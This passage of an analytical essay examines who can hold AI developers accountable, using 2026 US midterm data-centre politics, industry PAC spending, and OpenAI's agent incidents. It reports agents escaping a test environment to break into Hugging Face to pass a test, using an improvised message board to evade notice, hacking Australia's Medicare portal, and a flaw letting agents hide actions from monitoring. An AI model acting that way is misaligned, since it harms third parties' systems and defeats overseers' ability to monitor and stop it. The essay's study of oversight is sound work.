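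A company can also build somewhere else. The Cato Institute mentions a $15 billion expansion by Google in Malaysia, though Google may have planned it anyway. If companies respond to local bans by moving abroad, the noise and demand for water will affect people who cannot vote in Ohio.

### Did AI win the election for the Democrats?

Many Democrats campaigned hard against data centres. Sherrod Brown, who took Ohio's Senate seat, called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, wanted an immediate moratorium. Democrats ended long periods of Republican control in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all data-centre hot spots, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

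The best evidence that opposition to data centres gained Democrats votes is a survey of 1,000 adults in August, which the researchers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). About 65 percent opposed a data centre in their community. Of these opponents, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25 percent for the Republican. The link between opposing a data centre and planning to vote Democratic remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographic characteristics.

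That still doesn't show which caused which. Someone who turned against Trump because of high prices may also have turned against the data centres he was praising. The survey also recorded how people planned to vote more than two months before the election, not how they voted. And most Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted Republican.

Many other factors helped the Democrats. Most voters said inflation was causing them hardship, and more of them felt worse off than two years earlier, according to CBS News (2026). Most also thought Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy, that his immigration measures had gone too far and that military action against Iran had been wrong.

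The polls can't establish whether data centres decided the Ohio race. Brown won by 50 percent to 45.1. Each voter who switches parties changes the margin by two votes, so about 2.5 percent of voters switching because of data centres would account for all of it. The 55 percent of Ohio voters who called the issue crucial or major could easily include that many. If Ohio resembled the country, the people who put AI above everything else would have been too few to decide the race on their own. Keith Durkin of Ohio Northern University, whose own poll found most Ohioans opposed to data centres in their communities, cautioned against attributing the result directly to that opposition, FOX 2 Detroit reports.

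For some voters, data centres and the cost of living were probably the same issue. WVXU's reporter found people in several Ohio towns who already struggled with their bills and feared that data centres' demand for electricity would raise those bills further. For these voters, a candidate who attacked data centres was promising cheaper power.

### What the industry's money bought

AI companies and investors tried to influence the elections through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American campaigns as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates. They spent $79 million across 68 congressional races, as Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports. Most of it came from two networks:

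- **Leading the Future** wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.
- **Public First** wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

Two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. In November she lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races also lost.

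The primary results are harder to interpret. In a New York City primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and he lost. But Public First had spent about $15 million supporting him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats, so its victories there show very little.

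Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, found that the two networks had spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races on television and digital ads that largely avoided mentioning AI. Groups usually advertise on issues they think will move voters, so the pro-industry side evidently doubted that AI would help its candidates. In October OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

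Individual donors gave much larger sums. Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Olson argued that small groups with a great deal at stake tend to prevail over larger ones, and the Texas results suggest that their money does not always win elections. But such groups work mostly between elections, when legislators write the details of a law and few voters are watching, and Leading the Future still had just over $20 million in the bank.

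### Power bills and break-ins

In the August survey, 28 percent of respondents mentioned harm to the environment when asked about data centres. Another 15 percent mentioned their quality of life, including noise, and 10 percent mentioned higher utility costs. Residents can notice noise and higher bills directly. Only 13 percent expressed a broader distrust of AI and the companies behind it.

A power bill is a real cost, but it fits the cost test poorly because it does not depend on how the operation is going. The data centre uses about the same electricity whether its agents are scheduling hospital appointments or breaking into a server. Neighbours may even pay more when the operation goes well, because a successful company needs more computers. They have good reason to want fewer data centres, but their bills give them no reason to care which agents run there.

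The measures address that concern by limiting how much power or water a data centre may use, or by controlling whether a company may build one at all. None of the measures that WVXU and Trapnell describe covers what the computers do. Ohio's voters therefore have some influence over an AI-run operation's access to resources, but almost none over its conduct.

Supplies do matter, as the limit on troops did for the Americans in Vietnam. Anthropic is already short of computing power, so with fewer data centres its agents could do less work. But the company would decide which work to cut. It would presumably start with whatever earned least, and it might cut a dangerous training run last if the run promised a better model.

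A shortage also works slowly. A ban passed in 2026 would have little effect on a company with several years' worth of buildings under construction until those buildings were full. A town council also could not use its planning rules to stop an agent that escaped its test environment tomorrow.

One objection is that people used the data-centre measures to vote on AI as a whole because they had no other way to do so. The CBS exit poll gives this some support. Voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed data centres in their communities, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. But Angela Huffman, who helped organise the campaign against data centres in Upper Sandusky, told reporters that she did not oppose AI. She thought the industry had failed to consider local people. Because both kinds of voter cast the same vote, a company can treat the opposition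 as purely local and respond only with concessions such as quieter fans.

In the Algerian War, the conscripts France relied on to fight also witnessed what its army did. A conscript's family had a reason to follow the war while he served, and when he came home he could tell them what his unit had done. He could also refuse an order. When a company expands an AI-run operation with another 10,000 computers, it doesn't send anyone's relative to take part.

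Voters can still follow the news. Americans knew about the attack on Hugging Face, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic reached an enormous audience in September. But the effect of such news depends on the attention of people who have lost nothing themselves. The French campaign against torture also depended on a minority who cared about strangers. The United States has a similar minority, but the exit polls cannot show how large it is.

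### What the new Congress might do

Members of Congress, unlike town councils, can deal with the agents' conduct directly. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus, wants the Democratic majority in the House to make protecting Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires" a top priority. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, campaigned for a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a national ban on data centres, which would again affect supplies.

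By early December these were still proposals. Trump's administration prefers self-regulation, and he can veto any bill that lacks two-thirds support in both chambers. The Cato Institute therefore expects debate on the broad questions to stall in Washington and move to the states, whose legislatures have received more than 1,000 AI bills in their last two sessions.

Control of congressional committees matters sooner than legislation because the president cannot veto a subpoena. A committee can order American companies to hand over documents and send executives to testify. Senator Ed Markey has promised so many subpoenas that the technology companies will "need to plant new forests". If the committees use this power well, voters could learn what agents have done without waiting for a company to publish it. But companies may go to court to delay the demands, and some members may be more interested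 in questioning executives on television than in studying server logs.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents broke into Australian government websites in June, but nobody in Australia voted on 3 November. The best-documented case concerns Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the minister for government services released to parliament on 23 November.

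An agent running inside OpenAI without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to reach non-public data at a national health institute. It then tried a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia, and got the server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or personal information.

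OpenAI discovered this while reviewing billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded the case by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs, where nobody read the message until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the case nine days after the email.

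| Stage | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | Apparently nobody, for most of it |
| From OpenAI's record to its email | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | OpenAI, then Services Australia |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, though the Australian government also lost some time. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, gave two explanations to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He also said its staff had seen the break-in as a technical matter for technical people, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Both explanations are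 believable, but neither justifies making the owner of a vulnerable server wait a month.

Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have noticed the break-in on its own. This is the hardest case for the information test, because the people affected depended entirely on the operator to tell them. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended, but any organisation its review missed would still not know.

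### What the Australian parliament could compel

Two parliamentary inquiries wanted to question the companies. A Senate committee wrote to Altman and Dario Amodei, asking them to appear at a hearing on 1 October. CNA's *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* reports that neither would appear. OpenAI and a source familiar with Anthropic's position both cited the short notice. Five days later Kwon flew in to address a separate joint committee on AI, along with representatives of Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, but Altman did not attend.

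The Senate has considerable formal power over witnesses. It can summon people and documents and punish a refusal as contempt, though it seldom does, according to the Parliament of Australia's guide to the Senate. The maximum penalty is six months in prison or a fine of 5,000 Australian dollars for a person, and a fine of 25,000 Australian dollars for a corporation. Information Age reports that in the week before Kwon's appearance, OpenAI said it was spending over 500,000 US dollars a day on reviewing its agents' past behaviour, so the maximum corporate fine would have covered about 50 minutes of the review.

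Australian committees cannot compel company executives who are outside the country to testify, according to the Russian technology site article *Альтман и Амодей пропустят слушания в Сенате Австралии по ИИ* (2026). The threat of prison therefore has no force over someone who stays in California. A committee can take evidence from abroad by video link if the witness agrees, but legal protection for that evidence does not extend outside Australia, according to Parliament of Australia's *Oral evidence*. In practice, the committee could question only the people OpenAI chose to send. A summons might have compelled the company's staff in Australia to testify, but they probably knew much less about the agent than its engineers did.

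The committee could ask questions in public and recommend laws, but it also had no power to make OpenAI stop or change its tests. A parliament has much firmer control over its own ministers. The clearest account of the delay came out because an Australian senator, Fatima Payman, asked the government for its correspondence.

Australians did get some concessions from OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon began by apologising and said the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. OpenAI now monitors models in training as they work and promises to notify those affected immediately. When an agent got into a New South Wales government system around the end of September, OpenAI told the state within 48 hours. No law required this, and it was much faster than the 83 days between the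 Medicare break-in and the email.

Embarrassment may explain much of this, but the companies also want Australians as customers, and they want Australia to relax its copyright law so that they can train models on books and music. The companies have leverage too, because the government hopes they will invest in Australia. OpenAI needs Australia's goodwill much less than the Dutch needed American money in 1949, and it would need the goodwill of a smaller or poorer country even less.

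Australian voters may be able to improve on this arrangement. In an August survey, before the public knew about the Medicare case, 44 percent saw AI as a risk and 17 percent as an opportunity. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and is considering a duty to report incidents involving AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome such a duty. The government is also examining whether the break-in was illegal under existing law. With a duty to report, Australians could learn of an incident within days, and a court might impose a penalty. But people in the United States would still decide whether OpenAI runs such agents.

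Some political theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. For an operation like this one, nobody could have listed those people in advance. The agent was looking for health statistics and might have tried a dozen countries, and OpenAI needed weeks to find out whose systems its agents had entered. People affected this way can more realistically ask for prompt notice and compensation than for a vote.

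People affected by an AI-run operation can also hope that voters in the deploying state will act for them, as some of the French did for the Algerians. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the Medicare break-in in late September, about five weeks before the midterms, so Americans could have known about it when they voted. But the break-in had not harmed them, and the measures on their ballots would have let them object only to the building where the agent ran.

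## Whether the links add up to a constituency

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, hundreds of its agents escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They were looking for a way to pass the test, and no human told them to do it. The break-in was one episode in OpenAI's much larger effort to train and test its own agents, which continues. Directors, investors, employees, customers, officials and voters all had some connection with that effort, and the record is good enough to establish who knew, who paid and who gave the order to stop.

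### Who knew, and when

Some of OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the account of the June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used an improvised message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
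| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents using the board to move around the network | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after agents overloaded a shared server | The security team, whose leaders did not know about the board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents they were |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | The public, but not the culprit's name |
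| 20 July | OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI admitted its part | Everyone |

The people who saw the signs in May did not grasp how serious they were. The leaders who dealt with the overloaded server in July might have understood, but they had not heard about the signs. Their team rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had made a new board. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post the same day that they "should have".

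Hugging Face had to find the attack on its own. OpenAI contacted it on 16 July with a question about the incident, unaware that OpenAI's own agents were responsible, as Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Four days later OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials its investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same break-in. That was roughly ten days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

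Officials and outside researchers became involved later and had less information. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates exclude the signs in May and the decision of 27 June. Fifteen American states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and in late August Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena. In Europe, the duty to report serious incidents begins when a developer puts a model on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the model chiefly responsible never reached the market. CyberScoop reports that only a small number of OpenAI's staff used it.

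### Who paid

The agents harmed Hugging Face first, running their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloading four private code repositories. They also acted against OpenAI, reading 956 of its stored secrets. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected, so the customers whose payments support the company had no loss to complain about.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who said OpenAI probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing for its investigation. OpenAI hoped to take in $30 billion in 2026, a rate at which it would take in $15 million in less than five hours. The new safeguards cost more. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the monitored work, and it describes the delays to its research as a great cost, without giving a figure.

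Customers did not add to OpenAI's costs by leaving. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that so many subscribers were using OpenAI's new Astra models in September that the company stopped accepting new sign-ups for its $200 plan. By November investors were discussing a funding round that would value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion.

### Who ordered the retreats

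OpenAI retreated four times between July and September. Two of the retreats involved reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| The hacking tests, and research runs in which its best models could run code or use the internet | From 19 July | It restarted each kind of work separately under new security rules |
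| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | For two weeks, announced on 18 August | The largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | About 20 September | Both resumed on 1 October |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

Managers appear to have made these decisions, partly on the advice of staff. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the August pause as a way to gain time to improve safeguards, after the break-in and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Neither that post nor the one of 26 August credits a director, a customer or an official with the decision.

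The September pause came after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Shortly before the pause, the public had learned that agents collecting data from US government websites had gone beyond their tasks, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*.

Employees had the clearest influence on the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held the model back over concerns its own researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. So a warning from staff reached someone who could act on it. Directors on the Safety and Security Committee can also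 halt a release, but Jain was the one who explained this delay.

Officials may have influenced the timing of OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1. In July Altman told White House officials that AI development needed pacing, according to Ghaffary and Metz. OpenAI announced the delay the day before technology executives met President Trump. But nobody has published a government order, and the company's stated reasons are enough to explain what it did.

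ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that before OpenAI restarted training, it set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The agents succeeded in several ways and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws the agents had found, cut off internet access and resumed training after 11 days. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

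### Six groups and three tests

The Hugging Face case fits what the boards, investors, staff, customers, officials and voters did elsewhere.

| Group | Cost test | Information test | Recall test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boards | Weak. Outside directors mainly risk their reputation; founders risk fortunes, but they run the operation | Weak. Directors depend on the managers they supervise | Strong in law. In 2023 staff and investors reversed the OpenAI board's decision within five days |
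| Shareholders | Partial. They lose at most what they invested, and other people bear the rest | Good on finances, poor on what agents do | Weak where founders hold the votes, better at ordinary companies |
| Employees | Mixed. Many care about the danger, but most would lose money in a halt | The best of the six, though confidentiality limits what they can pass on | Strong for the few who control access, weak for the rest and declining |
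| Customers | Only when the harm reaches them | Good on their own use, poor on the developer's internal work | Strong over agents they run themselves; over a developer, only the largest have influence |
| Regulators | Weak. Officials mostly fear blame | Mostly what companies report, often late | Strong over sales, as in June 2026; weak over internal work |
| Voters in the deploying state | Weak. Power bills rise whether or not the agents behave | Mostly the news | Indirect and slow. Ballot measures cover buildings, not agents |

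Firms that run agents on someone else's model do better than this overall, so the difficult case is a developer's own internal work, such as OpenAI's tests.

### Why the groups don't simply add up

One could argue that such an operation has no home constituency, because no group in the table passes all three tests. Employees know the most about the agents but usually lose money if the work stops. Directors and officials can stop it but lose little if it continues. The people harmed, such as the staff of Hugging Face, may have no say. The premise that no group passes all three is well supported for developers, but less so for the few employees who control access to the models, who come fairly close.

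The next premise is that the groups can't easily pool what they have. Employees sign confidentiality agreements, and SB 53 protects only some of those who report a danger. The groups also want different things. A town council worries about noise and electricity, a pension fund about returns, and a safety researcher about losing control of the model, so a concession that satisfies one may do nothing for the others. Even within OpenAI, this was hard. In May one team had the information, in June the on-call staff had the power to stop the test, and in July the security leaders had the responsibility, but nobody brought the three together until after the attack. People at different institutions, some of whom may not legally talk to one another, will find it harder.

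The last premise is about competition. Dario Amodei of Anthropic stated it in an essay of 12 September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued that the industry must improve its most capable models more slowly. He promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, equal to an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but thought the details needed work. None of them promised to stop alone. Altman told his staff that some developers might not join a slowdown.

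An example with invented figures shows why that matters. Two developers would each lose $300 billion in a disaster. The chance of a disaster is 10 percent if both carry on, 9 percent if only one pauses for a year, and 4 percent if both do. A developer that pauses alone loses $20 billion of business to its rival. If both pause, each loses $5 billion. The table gives one developer's expected loss.

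| | The rival continues | The rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| It continues | $30bn | $7bn |
| It pauses | $47bn | $17bn |

Each company expects to lose less by carrying on, whatever its rival does, so both carry on and each expects to lose $30 billion. If both paused, each would expect to lose only $17 billion. An employee or director who pushes for a halt at one company is therefore asking it to accept an expected loss of $47 billion while its rival carries on, and her managers can sincerely answer that the public would be hardly any safer.

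Competition is a serious obstacle to pausing for a year but a much smaller one to pausing for two weeks. Pausing alone still cuts the developer's expected loss from the disaster by $3 billion, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than that in lost business. OpenAI's pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks, and its rivals did not have to match them. OpenAI also seems to have kept its competitive position. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat the best model in Anthropic's Fable line on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

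### "Who Can Say No?"

Rosenbacke and colleagues make this argument most fully in their October 2026 preprint. They hold that people are losing control of AI because organisations delegate it away step by step until no one is in a position to refuse, not because machines are taking it. Companies build AI and make the decisions, evaluators can inspect it and warn, investors mostly reward speed, and governments can act only within their borders.

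The preprint puts three questions to every developer, investor, regulator and user of AI:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An acceptable answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else could measure, and either a way to stop the run that somebody has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has done so. OpenAI could partly answer the opening question. After the break-in, it set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. When its monitoring raises the most severe kind of alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But OpenAI has not published the names of the people who make these decisions.

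Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three measures. In the simplest, every important decision would have a named owner, and the record would include any warning that person overrode. Each AI agent would also have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date. Reviewers would judge whether a decision was reasonable at the time, since punishing every bad outcome would teach people to choose whatever is easiest to defend. Such a record for 27 June would have contained the alert, the name of whoever let the test continue and their reason.

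Their second proposal is an independent supervisor inside each developer, with an employee's access and the authority to block certain actions, such as starting a very large training run. All the developers would pay into a common fund, so that none paid its own supervisor. The authors think the embedded evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised fall short because they can't stop anything.

The actions the supervisor could halt include letting agents operate outside a closed environment. But nobody at OpenAI gave the agents permission to leave in July, so there was no decision for a supervisor to veto. She would have needed to hear about the signs in May and have the power to suspend a test already under way. The paper's written route for raising concerns might have brought her the news, but the news didn't reach OpenAI's own security leaders.

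Developers would also publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A company that starts on the next generation before dealing with what the checkers found in the last one builds up what the authors call review debt. They do not claim that checking must take less time than building, and they accept that a long review can still be bad. In OpenAI's case, they note that about two months passed before anyone understood the first signs.

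The authors order these measures by how much cooperation each needs. A company could publish its decisions and figures next week without slowing down. A contract between developers would come later, and then a law. The contract's stops would take effect only after a set number of developers had signed, as some treaties do. The invented figures support this design. A developer that signs loses nothing if its rival refuses, because the contract does not yet bind it. If the rival also signs, the developer's expected loss falls from $30 billion to $17 billion. But this reasoning holds only if the signatories keep their word and every important developer signs. The authors expect that a company facing a very expensive stop might withdraw or move the work abroad.

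The preprint argues for these measures but does not test them. Its main evidence is a list of fifty older safeguards, from football referees to quarantine, nearly all of which began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. The authors chose the fifty themselves, so failed or forgotten attempts are probably missing. Some of the listed safeguards also failed. Switzerland's banking supervisor had broad powers and had worried about Credit Suisse for years, yet the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the subject, as they acknowledge.

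They also ask for something slightly different from a home constituency. A supervisor with a secure salary would lose little if the agents harmed strangers. She could reliably inform the other groups and give them a way to stop the work, but they would have to supply the reason for stopping it.

### Retreats that happened, and coalitions that formed

OpenAI retreated four times in three months in 2026, which counts against the claim that no one could say no. The record supports a narrower claim, that no one outside management made OpenAI retreat. Researchers helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, but they persuaded their managers rather than overruling them. Anthropic's postponement of its next model, which Amodei announced in November, was also a manager's choice. The only large retreat that a developer openly resisted that year was the one the Commerce Department ordered on Fable 5 in June.

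A better objection is that the colonial wars would fail the same examination. In France, soldiers supplied the information, a president chose to withdraw and voters approved the withdrawal, so no single group did all three. That is why the recall test allows a group to act with others. In politics, burdens, information and power are normally split between groups, and the split rules out a constituency only if the groups can't work together.

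Some of these links came together in 2026. The order on Fable 5 combined Amazon's information with the Commerce Department's power, and an Australian senator used parliament to obtain the emails about the Medicare break-in. Both coalitions relied on evidence that people outside the developer could examine, which was a model on sale in the first case and the government's own emails in the second. An unreleased model running inside OpenAI gives outsiders much less to examine.

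On paper, OpenAI's risk staff and California's attorney general could also form a coalition. The attorney general can receive warnings from the risk staff whom SB 53 protects, and also holds OpenAI to its commitments about the Safety and Security Committee. An engineer could therefore warn an elected official, who could press the company to stop. However, the danger would have to be catastrophic, and the break-in at Hugging Face may not qualify. In July and August the states were still asking OpenAI to preserve its documents.

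Time is another difficulty. French reservists published their letters in 1957, and France left Algeria five years later. The agents did much of their damage at Hugging Face within 13 hours. No coalition of outsiders can form that fast, so staff or automatic systems have to stop an attack in progress. But the constituency's task is to decide whether such testing should go on and under what conditions. OpenAI's tests produced warnings for about six weeks before the attack and resumed after it, so outsiders would have had time to take part in that decision if they had known.

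One informed group can tell the others, and in this case the victim did. Hugging Face detected the attack with its own systems and announced it before OpenAI knew its agents were involved, so its account did not depend on OpenAI. It helped that Hugging Face is an AI company with skilled engineers, whereas Services Australia never noticed a similar intrusion. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. Such records would inform every other group at once, though they might also reveal weaknesses that attackers could use.

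Companies can narrow these channels as well as open them. METR lost a contact inside OpenAI, Tomek Korbak, in one of the disputed dismissals there on 1 October, the day the company resumed training.

### When managers can undo the retreat

The pauses did happen, but managers who choose a retreat can also end it when they like. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and the company released a new flagship model 50 days after announcing that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model was its first public one rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). On another occasion, IT Brief UK reports, OpenAI limited a model's use inside the company and then partly restored it several weeks before telling the public, so people outside had no chance to object to the restart.

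In September OpenAI made a general promise to respond to unacceptable risks, "including by slowing or stopping" the development of systems it could not make safe enough. OpenAI also decides when a risk is unacceptable and when a safeguard is good enough, so the promise depends on the same managers.

A reversal can be justified. A company that stops work to repair a leak should resume once the leak is repaired, and OpenAI tested its defences by attacking them before it resumed. The reply would also count against other groups, because they reverse their retreats too. The Commerce Department lifted its order on Fable 5 after 18 days, and in 2025 Google withdrew the pledge on weapons that its employees had won in 2018.

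The French withdrawal from Algeria lasted because France could no longer undo it alone. By the summer of 1962 Algeria was an independent state, and a French leader who changed his mind would have had to start another war. A pause in training is easier to reverse. The computers are still there, the company is still paying for them, and a few managers can restart the run in an afternoon.

A developer could give outsiders a say in the restart. OpenAI, for example, could have agreed not to resume in October until METR and Redwood had checked its repairs. It would have given up less than by promising never to resume, and its managers would have shared control of the pause. The evaluators would need enough staff to check quickly, since every extra week would strengthen the case for going ahead without them. They would also need protection against losing their access if they refused to approve the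 restart.

Anthropic's delay of its next model is the next chance to try this. Amodei has not said that anyone outside the company must agree before training begins in January 2027.
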